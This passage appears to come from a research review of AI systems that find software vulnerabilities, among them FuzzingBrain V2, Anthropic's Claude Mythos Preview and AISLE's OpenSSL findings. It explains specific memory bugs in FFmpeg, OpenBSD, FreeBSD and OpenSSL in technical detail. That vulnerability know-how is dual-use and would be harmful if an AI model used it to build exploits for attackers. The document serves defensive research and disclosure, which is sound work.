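The other bug was in simdutf, a library used by the JavaScript system Node.js to check text and convert it between Unicode encodings. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause without naming the library, but the details match the FuzzingBrain team's report on simdutf. The function that converts UTF-16 text to UTF-8 had a fast path for ASCII characters that wrote the output before checking whether it would fit. If the caller provided a 10-byte buffer and the fast path handled 16 characters at once, it would write 16 bytes, six of them past the end of the buffer.

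The existing OSS-Fuzz target missed this bug because it called the standard conversion function with a buffer that was always large enough. The bug was in a variant, with a name ending in "_safe", that lets the caller set the buffer size. The model rated such functions as promising on the grounds that wrappers meant to provide safety often have mistakes in unusual cases. The system then created a target with very small buffers and confirmed the overflow within 12 minutes. The developers fixed the bug within a week. The FuzzingBrain team's post describes the fault as reading past the buffer, but the paper describes it as writing past it.

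### How FuzzingBrain V2 works

FuzzingBrain V2 is a redesign of the competition system. For each combination of fuzz target and sanitizer, it first works out which functions the target can reach. A model reads the target and divides the code into up to five features, such as the part of an image library that parses PNG chunks. Another agent examines the functions one at a time, because models tend to overlook some when given several at once.

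The agent records each suspected bug as a "suspicious point", which describes the fault and its place in the program's logic without giving line numbers, because models often hallucinate them. A second agent checks each point but rejects it only if it is certain that the bug is impossible. Sheng and colleagues reason that a failed attempt to trigger a bug wastes little effort, whereas a real bug rejected at this stage won't be found later.

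A third agent tries to write a proof of vulnerability. In each attempt it writes a Python program that generates three inputs. After 15 failed attempts it can also trace which functions an input reached. Meanwhile, a fuzzer mutates the failed inputs. The system also makes seeds from suspicions that the checking agent rejected, and one of these seeds led to a bug in Wireshark.

### Results on the planted bugs

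Sheng and colleagues tested V2 on the 40 planted C bugs from the final. The table compares V2 with other systems and with the plain fuzzing Zhang and colleagues ran as a control.

| System | Bugs found, of 40 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 | 36 | Right target and sanitizer, up to 2 hours and $150 for a delta scan or 4 hours and $400 for a full scan |
| Plain fuzzing | 30 | Right target, up to 6 hours on 16 processor cores, three runs combined |
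| Atlantis | 29 | Competition final |
| Claude Code | 26 | Right target and sanitizer, up to 2 hours with human guidance |
| Original FuzzingBrain | 14 | Competition final |

The lead over Atlantis doesn't show that V2 would have won the final. Atlantis had to choose among many targets while handling several tasks at once. V2 also used newer models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Three of V2's developers had co-written Zhang and colleagues' study of the final, so they knew the planted bugs in detail.

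Plain fuzzing is a fairer comparison. V2 found six more bugs than plain fuzzing did, but that number understates the difference. Plain fuzzing had found at least three of the four bugs that V2 missed, so V2 must have found at least nine of the ten that plain fuzzing missed. These include the two bugs in curl's invented protocols that none of the seven finalists had found. For one of them, the agent read an encryption key in the source code and wrote a program to encrypt its input correctly.

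Another hard bug was in code that handled timestamps in a server's reply. The code used the seconds value as a position in an array with entries numbered 0 to 59. Clocks occasionally add a leap second, numbered 60, which is one past the end of the array. An earlier check rejected most timestamps with 60 seconds but accepted certain historical ones. After tracing showed that its inputs were not reaching the faulty function, the agent tried real leap seconds from the past until one passed the check.

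Sheng and colleagues also removed parts of V2 to measure what each contributed. The full system found nine of the 12 bugs that the team had classed as hard. Without tracing and the other tools for examining a running program, it found 28 bugs, including only one hard one. Without the component that tested and mutated inputs for individual suspicious points, it found 19, none of them hard. The model therefore needed to try inputs and learn where they failed, as well as read the code, to find the hard bugs.

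The experiment cost $1,786 in model use. About $945 went on the unsuccessful search for the last four bugs, judging by the costs recorded when V2 found other bugs. On a real project, where nobody knows whether any bugs remain, a user would have to decide when to stop searching.

### V2 on real projects

The paper gives two different counts of the real bugs V2 found. Its summary lists 29 zero-days in 12 projects, all confirmed and fixed, but the main text lists 41 in 19 projects, with 26 confirmed and 23 fixed. At a budget of about $200 per project, the 19 projects come to roughly $3,800, or $93 per reported bug, not counting any projects in which V2 found nothing.

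Many of the 41 bugs, including those in CUPS, UPX and Avro, are also among FuzzingBrain's 62, so the two totals can't be added. Sheng and colleagues write that they began using V2 on real projects in early 2026, but the team's timeline shows work on CUPS starting in October or November 2025 and fuzzing of simdutf in December. Some bugs credited to V2 may therefore have come from an earlier version or from ordinary fuzzing with model-written targets.

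V2 counts a location as a vulnerability if an input reliably causes a crash there that a sanitizer detects. This makes every report reproducible, but maintainers may still reject some, as happened with POI.

### Running Atlantis outside the competition

All seven finalists released their code, but most systems were hard to use because they depended on the competition's cloud servers. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that lets such systems run locally on any project in the OSS-Fuzz format. Users can limit each system's processor cores, memory and spending on language models. Several systems can work on the same project and exchange seeds, proofs of vulnerability and patches.

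Chin and colleagues note that a single system without a spending limit can spend more than $1,000 an hour. When a system reaches its limit, the framework blocks its further requests to the models.

Chin and colleagues adapted Atlantis to the OSS-CRS framework and ran it on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, where it found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. These projects come with working fuzz targets, so Atlantis started with much the same help as in the final. According to Woeste, by May 2026 Team Atlanta had used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP and the boot loader U-Boot. Maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed another eight.

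## Anthropic's models on FFmpeg and other open-source code

The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge started with working fuzz targets and, in most tasks, a diff. In 2026, Anthropic published two reports on searches that started with only a project's source code, ordinary testing tools and a request to find vulnerabilities. The first report appeared on 5 February, the same day as Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In the report, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, and that they had validated all of them. The report describes three of these vulnerabilities.

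### Three bugs found with Opus 4.6

The researchers put Claude in a virtual machine with the latest version of a project, standard programs such as Python, and tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, but gave it no special instructions on how to use them. They concentrated on memory errors, which a crash or a sanitizer can confirm. Claude then removed duplicate crashes and ranked the rest by importance, and human researchers checked each remaining bug. For the first batch, they also wrote the patches by hand.

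To find bugs in GhostScript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, the model first tried fuzzing and then read through the code, but found nothing significant either way. It then searched the commit history and found a change that addressed a security problem. It looked for other places that called the same function, found one that still had the problem, and wrote a file that crashed GhostScript. This is variant analysis, as in Big Sleep's run on SQLite, except that here the model picked the commit itself.

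After fuzzing and reading the code had failed again in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, the model searched for functions that often cause bugs and found several calls to strcat in a row. This C function appends one string to another without checking that the result fits. Joining three 20-character strings takes 61 bytes, including the zero byte at the end, and would overflow a 50-byte buffer. According to Carlini and colleagues, existing fuzzers had rarely run this code because an input has to meet many conditions to reach it.

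Finding the third bug, in the GIF library CGIF, required understanding the format. GIF files use LZW compression, which replaces repeated sequences of pixels with single codes. The encoder stores each new sequence in a dictionary of at most 4,096 entries. When the dictionary is full, the encoder writes a "clear" code and starts a new dictionary. CGIF reserved room for one code per pixel, plus one clear code at the start and one code at the end. According to Anthropic's public record of the bug, *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), this calculation left out the clear codes for later resets.

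Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels in 256 colours. The dictionary starts with 258 entries (the colours and two special codes), which leaves 3,838 for sequences. If no pair of neighbouring pixels repeats before a reset, every code stands for only one pixel and adds one entry to the dictionary:

100,000 ÷ 3,838 ≈ 26 resets

The encoder then writes about 100,028 codes into a space for 100,002.

Random pixels wouldn't cause this overflow. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of colours, and on average the dictionary contains about 1,900 of them, or 3%. So about 3% of the time, the next pair is already in the dictionary and one code represents two pixels. Over the whole image, this saves nearly 3,000 codes, far more than the 26 extra ones. A fuzzer could therefore run every line of the encoder and still miss the bug, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

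The CGIF bug is in code that writes GIF files, so it is not a parser bug. GhostScript and OpenSC both read external data, but the bug descriptions are too brief to show whether the faulty functions were part of the parsing code.

Two people on the oss-security mailing list questioned how important the maintainers considered these bugs. Joe Malcolm (2026) traced the three fixes two weeks after the announcement and found that none of the bugs had a CVE and only CGIF's fix had been released. Schwartz (2026), a Gentoo Linux developer, quoted OpenSC's pull request, which called strcat "a magnet" for static analysis tools and CVEs. He thought the maintainers had replaced it only to stop the reports. That is his interpretation, but Anthropic described inputs that crashed GhostScript and CGIF and none that crashed OpenSC.

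Anthropic's account of CGIF is inconsistent too. In February, the researchers praised Opus 4.6's proof of concept. The public record lists the bug as found by a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, through static analysis, and as not yet reproduced. It also shows that CGIF released a patch on 19 January 2026, the day Anthropic reported the bug, so the maintainer evidently accepted that it was real.

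A collaboration with Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, provides a better check on the model's accuracy. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Anthropic later wrote that it had sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by this model and that all were real. If the two figures describe the same work, about one in five of the bugs counted as a vulnerability.

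### The search with Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it did not plan to make generally available. It gave access to selected companies and organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they searched open-source projects themselves in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

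Their simple scaffold used a container, a closed environment without internet access, that held the project's source code and a working copy of the program. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude, inside the container with a one-paragraph prompt that was essentially an instruction to find a vulnerability. The model read the code to identify possible vulnerabilities and ran the program to test them, adding debugging code or using a debugger where it helped. Each run ended with either a report that there was no bug or a bug report with an input that demonstrated it.

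To keep many parallel runs from finding the same bug, the researchers told each agent to focus on a different file. They first had Claude rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files and worked down. Finally, another agent judged whether each reported bug was "real and interesting", which removed faults that only matter in very unusual situations.

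Each run came with a file to start from, so the model did not have to search a whole project at once. Because of the rating, the first runs, and perhaps most of the runs, also went to parsers. If many of the resulting bugs are in parsers, that may be partly because the agents looked there first.

### The H.264 bug in FFmpeg

The best-known parser-related bug from this search was in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. An H.264 frame consists of macroblocks, 16-by-16-pixel squares, grouped into slices. After decoding, a deblocking filter smooths the edges between macroblocks. In some cases, the filter is allowed to use a neighbouring macroblock only if it belongs to the same slice, so FFmpeg keeps a table with the slice number of every macroblock in the frame.

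Each entry in the table is a 16-bit number, so it can hold values from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. Before decoding a frame, FFmpeg fills every byte of the table with −1, which sets all 16 bits of each entry to 1 and gives the value 65,535. This is a sentinel, meaning that no slice owns the position. The comparison, simplified, is:

```
same_slice = (table[neighbour] == current_slice)

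slice 3:       65,535 == 3        false
slice 65,535:  65,535 == 65,535   true
```

A macroblock at the left edge of the frame has no left neighbour, and the table's padding in that position contains the sentinel. The test gives the right answer for slice 3. But if a frame has 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535, which equals the sentinel, so FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as a real one in the same slice. It then writes outside the memory reserved for the frame's data.

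The SQLite bug that Big Sleep found in 2024 also came from a sentinel of −1, but in that case the code did not account for the sentinel occurring. In FFmpeg, the sentinel was safe until an ordinary number grew large enough to equal it.

A fuzzer is unlikely to build a frame with 65,536 slices. In a valid video, each slice contains at least one 256-pixel macroblock, so the frame would need at least 16,777,216 pixels, about twice as many as a 4K frame. Testers usually choose small seed files because the decoder processes them faster, so the fuzzer would have to enlarge the frame and add tens of thousands of slices, each with a header that the decoder accepts.

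Coverage feedback does little to guide a fuzzer toward this bug, because the decoder runs the same code for the thousandth slice as for the second. Common fuzzers also record how often each piece of code ran, but they group the counts into a few ranges, and the top range covers everything from 128 up. A frame with 60,000 slices therefore looks no closer to the bug than one with 200.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. That is less testing than it may seem. A full-HD frame has 8,160 macroblocks, so if the decoder runs the line once per macroblock, it would reach five million runs in 613 frames, or about 25 seconds of video. The total also doesn't show how many different slice counts the tools tried.

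Whether this is a parsing bug depends on which code is considered at fault. The deblocking filter makes the wrong comparison after FFmpeg has read the slice. But the excessive number of slices comes from the file, and the code that reads slice headers could have rejected it. FFmpeg lacked an upper limit on the number of slices, much as SQLite's FTS5 lacked a minimum for szLeaf.

The sentinel dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added the H.264 decoder, and a 2010 reorganisation of the code turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the vulnerability critical, because a file that triggers it makes FFmpeg write only a few bytes outside the correct area of memory, which they thought an attacker would find hard to exploit.

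The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, which cost roughly $10,000 in total and found multiple bugs, including some in the H.264, H.265 and AV1 decoders. FFmpeg 8.1 fixed three of the vulnerabilities. The researchers reported no false positives in FFmpeg, which they attributed to using AddressSanitizer as the oracle.

### Bugs in FFmpeg's file readers

Anthropic has since published records of FFmpeg bugs that are more clearly in parsers. Two are in demuxers, the parsers that separate a media file into its video, audio and other streams.

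One of these demuxers reads DHAV, a format for recordings from surveillance cameras. To work out how long a recording lasts, FFmpeg reads a date from a block of data and has to make sure that 20 bytes of the block lie inside its buffer. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* includes the one-line fix. In simplified form, the code rejected the block in these cases:

```
before:  pos + 20 > buffer_pos + buffer_size
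after:   pos - buffer_pos > buffer_size - 20
```

With ordinary numbers, the two conditions mean the same thing. But if pos is close to the largest possible value, adding 20 can overflow and produce a negative result. The first condition is then false, and the program accepts a position far outside the buffer. The new version avoids the overflow by subtracting first, and an earlier part of the check has already excluded any pos below buffer_pos. Ada Logics, which also checked the AI Cyber Challenge's unplanted bugs, confirmed this bug and rated it high-severity.

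The other demuxer reads MPEG-TS, a format used in television broadcasting. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CEP8Y9M0 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, the code detected when the stated size of a JPEG-XS header was larger than the packet containing it, and stopped processing the packet. But it kept a pointer to the packet's memory. Another function then released that memory, and the demuxer later used the pointer, which is a use-after-free. Anthropic proposed that the code do the same clean-up after this error as after a normal packet. Searching for missing length checks would not find this bug, because the check was present and worked.

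Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a bug in the decoder for Dirac, another video format. The tester could check the bug with an ordinary fuzzing setup, by running the input through a fuzz target for that decoder. In such a case, the model supplies the input that triggers the bug.

AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis, says it reported 21 security issues in FFmpeg in late July and then found six more high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, after both Google and Anthropic had scanned the code that year. Anthropic's many unreported findings may include some of the same bugs, so AISLE's count doesn't measure how many Mythos Preview missed.

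### Two bugs in network code

The oldest bug in the April report had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, numbers every byte it sends, and a receiver can use an option called SACK to report which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between these ranges. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start.

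The missing check would have been harmless without a second mistake. TCP's 32-bit sequence numbers eventually wrap round to 0, so OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign of the result. This works only if the numbers are less than 2³¹ apart. If the unchecked start of a range was about 2³¹ away from the numbers it was compared with, OpenBSD could calculate that the range began both before a gap and after the last byte already reported, which is impossible. It would then delete the only gap in its list, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, write through a null pointer and crash.

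Carlini and colleagues found this bug in about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

CVE-2026-4747 is a much simpler bug in the operating system FreeBSD. FreeBSD's code for authenticating remote procedure calls (requests to run a function on another computer) copied data from a packet into a 128-byte buffer, starting 32 bytes in. That left room for 96 bytes, but the only check allowed up to 400, so the copy could run 304 bytes past the end. Mythos Preview found the 17-year-old bug after several hours of scanning hundreds of files in FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system.

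Both bugs involve numbers or lengths that arrive in a packet, but finding them required different skills. For the FreeBSD bug, a reader only has to compare the limit with the space left in the buffer. A reader who noticed the missing check in OpenBSD might well have dismissed it, because the crash also depends on how two comparisons fail elsewhere in the function. Carlini and colleagues think the FreeBSD case shows the value of having a model check every important file, even those a person would assume someone had already checked.

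### Seven thousand entry points

Anthropic also compares its models on roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. The researchers run each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into these projects and grade the worst crash it produces on a five-level scale. Level 1 is a basic crash, and the higher levels measure how much control over the program a crash could give.

| Model | Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | Share of entry points |
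|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | about 250 to 275 | about 4% |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | about 8.5% |

Mythos Preview produced more than twice as many crashes at these levels as either earlier model. It also reached the higher levels more often than the earlier models, which each produced one crash at level 3 and none above it.

This comparison is more systematic than a report of a few selected bugs, because every model had the same entry points and the same number of attempts. But the figures count entry points rather than distinct bugs, so one bug can produce five crashes if five entry points lead to the same faulty parser. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many of the crashes were already known, how much each run cost or how many crashes an ordinary fuzzer would have found in the same time. The comparison with a fuzzer matters because plain fuzzing found more than half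 of the planted bugs in DARPA's final.

### From "thousands" to patched bugs

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Human reviewers had examined only 198 of the reports by then. The reviewers, security contractors paid by Anthropic, gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this level of agreement held for the remaining findings, they would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

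The 198 reports may not have been typical, because Anthropic sent the contractors the bugs it judged most severe first, and a bug that looks severe may also have clearer evidence. Agreement on severity also doesn't measure the share of reports that describe a real bug. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities.

Anthropic later set up a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded its May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

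| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures cover several Claude models. By August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) was describing Claude Mythos 5 as the successor to Mythos Preview in the project, so the growth since May comes from more than one model.

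The largest number on the dashboard is 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities before anyone has checked them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376, or about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 as real, a rate of 94.2%. The rate includes bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because normal input can't reach the faulty code. It is therefore a good measure of how often the model reported a nonexistent bug, but not of how often it found a new and important one.

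Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported vulnerabilities directly to maintainers without this independent review. According to the dashboard, these may include false positives. In November, three of the dashboard's totals fell because Anthropic had discovered that many reported findings duplicated its own and had withdrawn others.

The dashboard also compares Claude's severity ratings with the outside firm's for 1,868 findings, which is a better test of Claude's ratings than the 198 reports provided.

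| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm rated it lower | Firm rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 | – | 7 |

The overall agreement of 88% is almost the same as in April, but the firms agreed with only 56% of Claude's critical ratings, usually lowering the rest to high. The April estimate of more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities therefore looks much less reliable than the estimate for high-severity ones. The firms rated 1,411 of these 1,868 findings as high or critical. That supports a claim of well over a thousand serious bugs, though this count came seven months later and newer models contributed to it.

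Critics focused on how few of the bugs maintainers had fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) wrote in June that almost none had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that withholding the details was a big problem. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a security company that writes CVE entries, calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. By November the share was about 13%.

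A low patch rate doesn't show that the bugs are false positives. Maintainers need time to write and release fixes, and Anthropic says human review limits how many bugs it can report. Anthropic explained in its May update that finders, by convention, keep details private for 90 days, or for around 45 days after a patch if one is released earlier. But outsiders can't check a bug until a maintainer fixes it or the details become public.

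Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes so that outsiders can partly verify its bug reports later. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and changing even one letter of the text changes it. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the ledger entry. A match proves that the report existed in the same form when the entry was made, but not that the bug was real or new.

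Some bugs in the ledger were not new. VulnCheck noted bugs that maintainers may have fixed independently, and one in OpenSSL that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. The results were also hard to count from public records alone. An earlier VulnCheck search found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited the company's researchers and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing.

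### Parsers among the published bugs

By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 public CVE records, which cover 91 separate findings because some bugs received two CVE numbers. Of the 95 records, 68 concern memory errors or integer errors that can lead to them. The others include faulty permission checks in web applications and mistakes in verifying certificates and signatures.

Judging by their titles, about a third of the 91 published findings are in code that reads a file, a message or text in a defined format. Some of the others may be too, but their titles give only the location of the crash. A finding is published only after Anthropic has reported it, the waiting period has ended and somebody has issued a CVE, so these 91 are not a random sample of everything the models found.

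Several of the bugs closely resemble textbook parsing mistakes. In rabbitmq-c, a library for exchanging messages between programs, a calculation using a message frame's length went below zero and wrapped round to a huge number, which led to an out-of-bounds read. The same error occurs when a parser subtracts a 4-byte header from a stated length of 2. In the antivirus program ClamAV, a count read from a 7z archive caused an integer overflow and then a buffer overflow.

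LibreOffice, an office suite, had 12 of the 95 records, most of them in code that imports documents, drawings or fonts. One was in its reader for DXF, a technical drawing format. The reader stored a 32-bit number in a 16-bit field, which is numeric truncation, as in CVE-2025-6965. A count of 65,537 would become 1, and a program could then reserve memory for one item but copy 65,537.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* also follows up on its February report on GhostScript. Trail of Bits, which had reviewed the findings, sent the developers six more high-severity bugs with a patch for each. The file names suggest that the bugs are in different kinds of code. One file interprets font programs that come with a document, and another evaluates mathematical functions stored in it, but two others produce output for printers.

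Some published findings lacked the crash-based confirmation that Carlini and colleagues emphasise. Two later reports on OpenSC relied on static analysis and did not reproduce a fault. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* describes a parser for configuration profiles that copied data into a 32-byte buffer without checking the length. The security firm and the maintainer agreed that the bug was real and of low severity, and it received a CVE. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2BX2DMM1 · opensc*, the unchecked data was a smart card's response, and the firm rated the bug as medium severity. An expert may be able to confirm mistakes this plain by reading the code, but a claim that depends on several conditions, like the OpenBSD bug, is much harder to confirm without running the program.

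### Programs without source code

All the bugs described so far were in programs whose source code the model could read. Companies usually distribute commercial software only as a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces. A binary often lacks the names of functions and variables, and one that has had them removed is called "stripped". A bug such as a missing length check is still present in the binary, but the reader has to work out which number is a length.

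Carlini and colleagues searched closed-source software in two steps. Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code from the binary. An agent then received both the reconstruction and the binary, and searched the reconstruction for vulnerabilities, with instructions to check its conclusions against the binary where appropriate. This check is necessary because the model can introduce bugs into the reconstruction that the binary doesn't have. As with open-source projects, the researchers ran the agent many times. They did all this offline and followed the rules of each company's bug bounty programme.

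The April report also describes bugs in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that could let an attacker crash servers remotely and others in smartphone firmware, the software built into the device. At publication, none of these bugs had been both patched and made public. The report names no products, gives no total, and provides only hashes for two of the bug reports. The dashboard doesn't include these bugs because it covers only open-source software.

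## Cryptography libraries: certificates, message formats and logic bugs

Cryptography libraries are a harder test for AI systems than media software, because some of their worst bugs cause no crash. Programs use these libraries to encrypt data and to check who is at the other end of a connection. A library can accept a forged certificate without any visible sign of error, whereas a video player that misreads a damaged file shows a picture that looks wrong.

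The libraries also contain a lot of parsing code. Certificates and many other security formats use ASN.1, a notation for structured data. In its usual binary form, each value consists of a type, a length and the contents, and the contents can be further values:

```
30 06          a sequence, 6 bytes long
   02 01 05    an integer, 1 byte long, with the value 5
   02 01 07    an integer, 1 byte long, with the value 7
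```

The parser must check every type and length, and that no inner value extends beyond the value that contains it. CMS and its predecessor, PKCS#7, are formats for signed or encrypted messages such as secure email. Both nest ASN.1 values many levels deep, as does PKCS#12, a file format that stores a private key with its certificates.

Teams including Google's had already audited OpenSSL for over two decades, and fuzzers had tested it for millions of CPU-hours, according to *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* by Fort, the founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE.

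### Twelve OpenSSL bugs

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL's developers disclosed and fixed 12 vulnerabilities. AISLE announced in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* that its AI system had discovered all of them. In that day's *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, Mraz (2026), the project's chief technology officer, credited AISLE researchers with reporting all 12. A researcher at Metadust independently reported one of them 33 days after AISLE did. The advisory doesn't mention AI, so the claim that AI found the vulnerabilities rests on AISLE's word.

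| Vulnerability | Input or code concerned | Fault | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-15467 | CMS message | Write past the end of a buffer | High |
| CVE-2025-11187 | PKCS#12 file | Write past the end of a buffer, or invalid pointer | Moderate |
| CVE-2025-69419 | PKCS#12 file | Write before the start of a buffer | Low |
| CVE-2025-69421 | PKCS#12 file | Null pointer | Low |
| CVE-2026-22795 | PKCS#12 file | Value of the wrong type used as a pointer | Low |
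| CVE-2026-22796 | PKCS#7 message | Value of the wrong type used as a pointer | Low |
| CVE-2025-69420 | Timestamp response | Value of the wrong type used as a pointer | Low |
| CVE-2025-66199 | Compressed certificate in TLS 1.3 | Too much memory reserved | Low |
| CVE-2025-15468 | Cipher number in a QUIC connection | Null pointer | Low |
| CVE-2025-68160 | Buffering of output | Write outside a buffer | Low |
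| CVE-2025-15469 | Command-line signing tool | Data beyond 16 MB ignored | Low |
| CVE-2025-69418 | OCB encryption | Last bytes left unencrypted | Low |

Nine of the 12 bugs are memory errors, one wastes memory, and the signing and OCB bugs are logic errors. Seven of the 12 involve ASN.1 files or messages, so this release is better evidence about parsing code than Big Sleep's two best-known SQLite bugs.

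In some of the seven, though, the decoding worked. In CVE-2025-11187, OpenSSL correctly read from a PKCS#12 file how long a key should be. The code that checks the file's integrity then used this length without checking that the key would fit in its 64-byte buffer, so a stated length of 100 would make it write 36 bytes past the end. OpenSSL rated the bug only "Moderate" because PKCS#12 files usually hold the user's own private keys, and applications rarely accept them from strangers.

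### The most serious bug

CVE-2025-15467 is a missing length check in OpenSSL. Encryption methods such as AES-GCM need an initialization vector (IV), a value that should be different for each message. The sender includes the IV in the message, along with its length. OpenSSL copied the IV into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fit. If the buffer holds 16 bytes and the message contains a 40-byte IV, the copy writes 24 bytes past the end.

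OpenSSL made this copy before checking whether the message was authentic, so the sender didn't need a valid key. The bug affected versions from 3.0 onwards but not the older 1.1.1, which makes it much newer than some of the others. According to AISLE, three of the 12 bugs dated from 1998 to 2000.

The January advisory described only one type of CMS message as affected. In *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)*, Mraz (2026) added a second type in February, after Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix found that it caused the same overflow. The list of fixed versions stayed the same, so the January fix evidently covered both. AISLE's system or its reviewers had found the faulty copy but apparently not every message type that could trigger it.

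### Small mistakes in PKCS#12 and its relatives

Three of the low-severity bugs have the same cause. When the type of an ASN.1 value isn't fixed in advance, OpenSSL stores the value in a union, a piece of memory that can hold different kinds of data, alongside a label for the type. The union holds the address of a byte string, but it holds a true-or-false value directly, as a number from 0 to 255. Code that reads the union as a string without checking the label can use 255 as an address, and the program crashes when it tries to read there.

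According to Mraz, AISLE reported one of the three on 16 December 2025 and the other two on 8 January 2026, all under the same researcher's name. The dates are consistent with variant analysis, but AISLE doesn't explain in its announcements how the system found the bugs.

In CVE-2025-69419, OpenSSL treated a failure code as a length. A PKCS#12 file can contain a display name in UTF-16, which OpenSSL converts to UTF-8. The character €, for example, takes 2 bytes in UTF-16 and 3 in UTF-8. If the name was just this character, OpenSSL passed the number of remaining input bytes, 2, to the writing function as the free space in the output buffer. The function needed 3 bytes, so it returned −1 to indicate failure without writing the character. OpenSSL added the −1 to the output length, which went from 0 to −1, and then wrote the terminating zero byte one byte before the start of the buffer.

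A fuzz target could easily miss this bug. OpenSSL's PKCS12_parse function takes a different path through the code, so a target that calls only PKCS12_parse would never reach it. To reach the bug, the target has to retrieve the display name separately.

### What AISLE has disclosed about its method

AISLE has published only an outline of its method. The system scans the code, analyses and sorts suspected bugs, builds an exploit if needed, and writes and checks a patch. People choose the projects and oversee the system, but AISLE says they do not search for the bugs. They also review the reports and fixes for prominent projects. Fort wrote in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that the system uses several models, and TechRadar reported that it gives potential threats priority scores.

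These accounts omit the models' names, the cost, the number of runs, the number of false alarms and whether a sanitizer confirmed the memory errors. AISLE sent OpenSSL full instructions for reproducing each bug, and OpenSSL's developers accepted all 12, which is strong evidence that the bugs were real. But people outside AISLE can't tell how often its system is right, because they don't know how many suspected bugs its researchers discarded.

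AISLE also has a commercial interest in the results. Fort wrote that it sells the same system as a product, and he presented the OpenSSL work as proof of what the system can do. In October 2026 AISLE announced that it was joining Cohere, a developer of AI models. The advisory does support AISLE's statement that OpenSSL adopted its fixes for five of the 12 bugs, since it lists AISLE researchers as developers of five fixes.

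The 12 out of 12 figure also depends on who else was reporting bugs at the time. AISLE found three of the four vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's September 2025 release and five of the seven in April 2026. Other teams independently reported three of those five. One of the three was an out-of-bounds read in encryption code, which Anthropic reported 63 days after AISLE. Fort considers this consistent with his view that the system around a model matters more than the model. One shared bug is weak evidence for that, because the date of a report also depends on when a team starts looking.

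A commenter on AISLE's post relayed a remark that none of the 12 bugs affected BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL. If that is right, AISLE's result may partly reflect the condition of OpenSSL's code.

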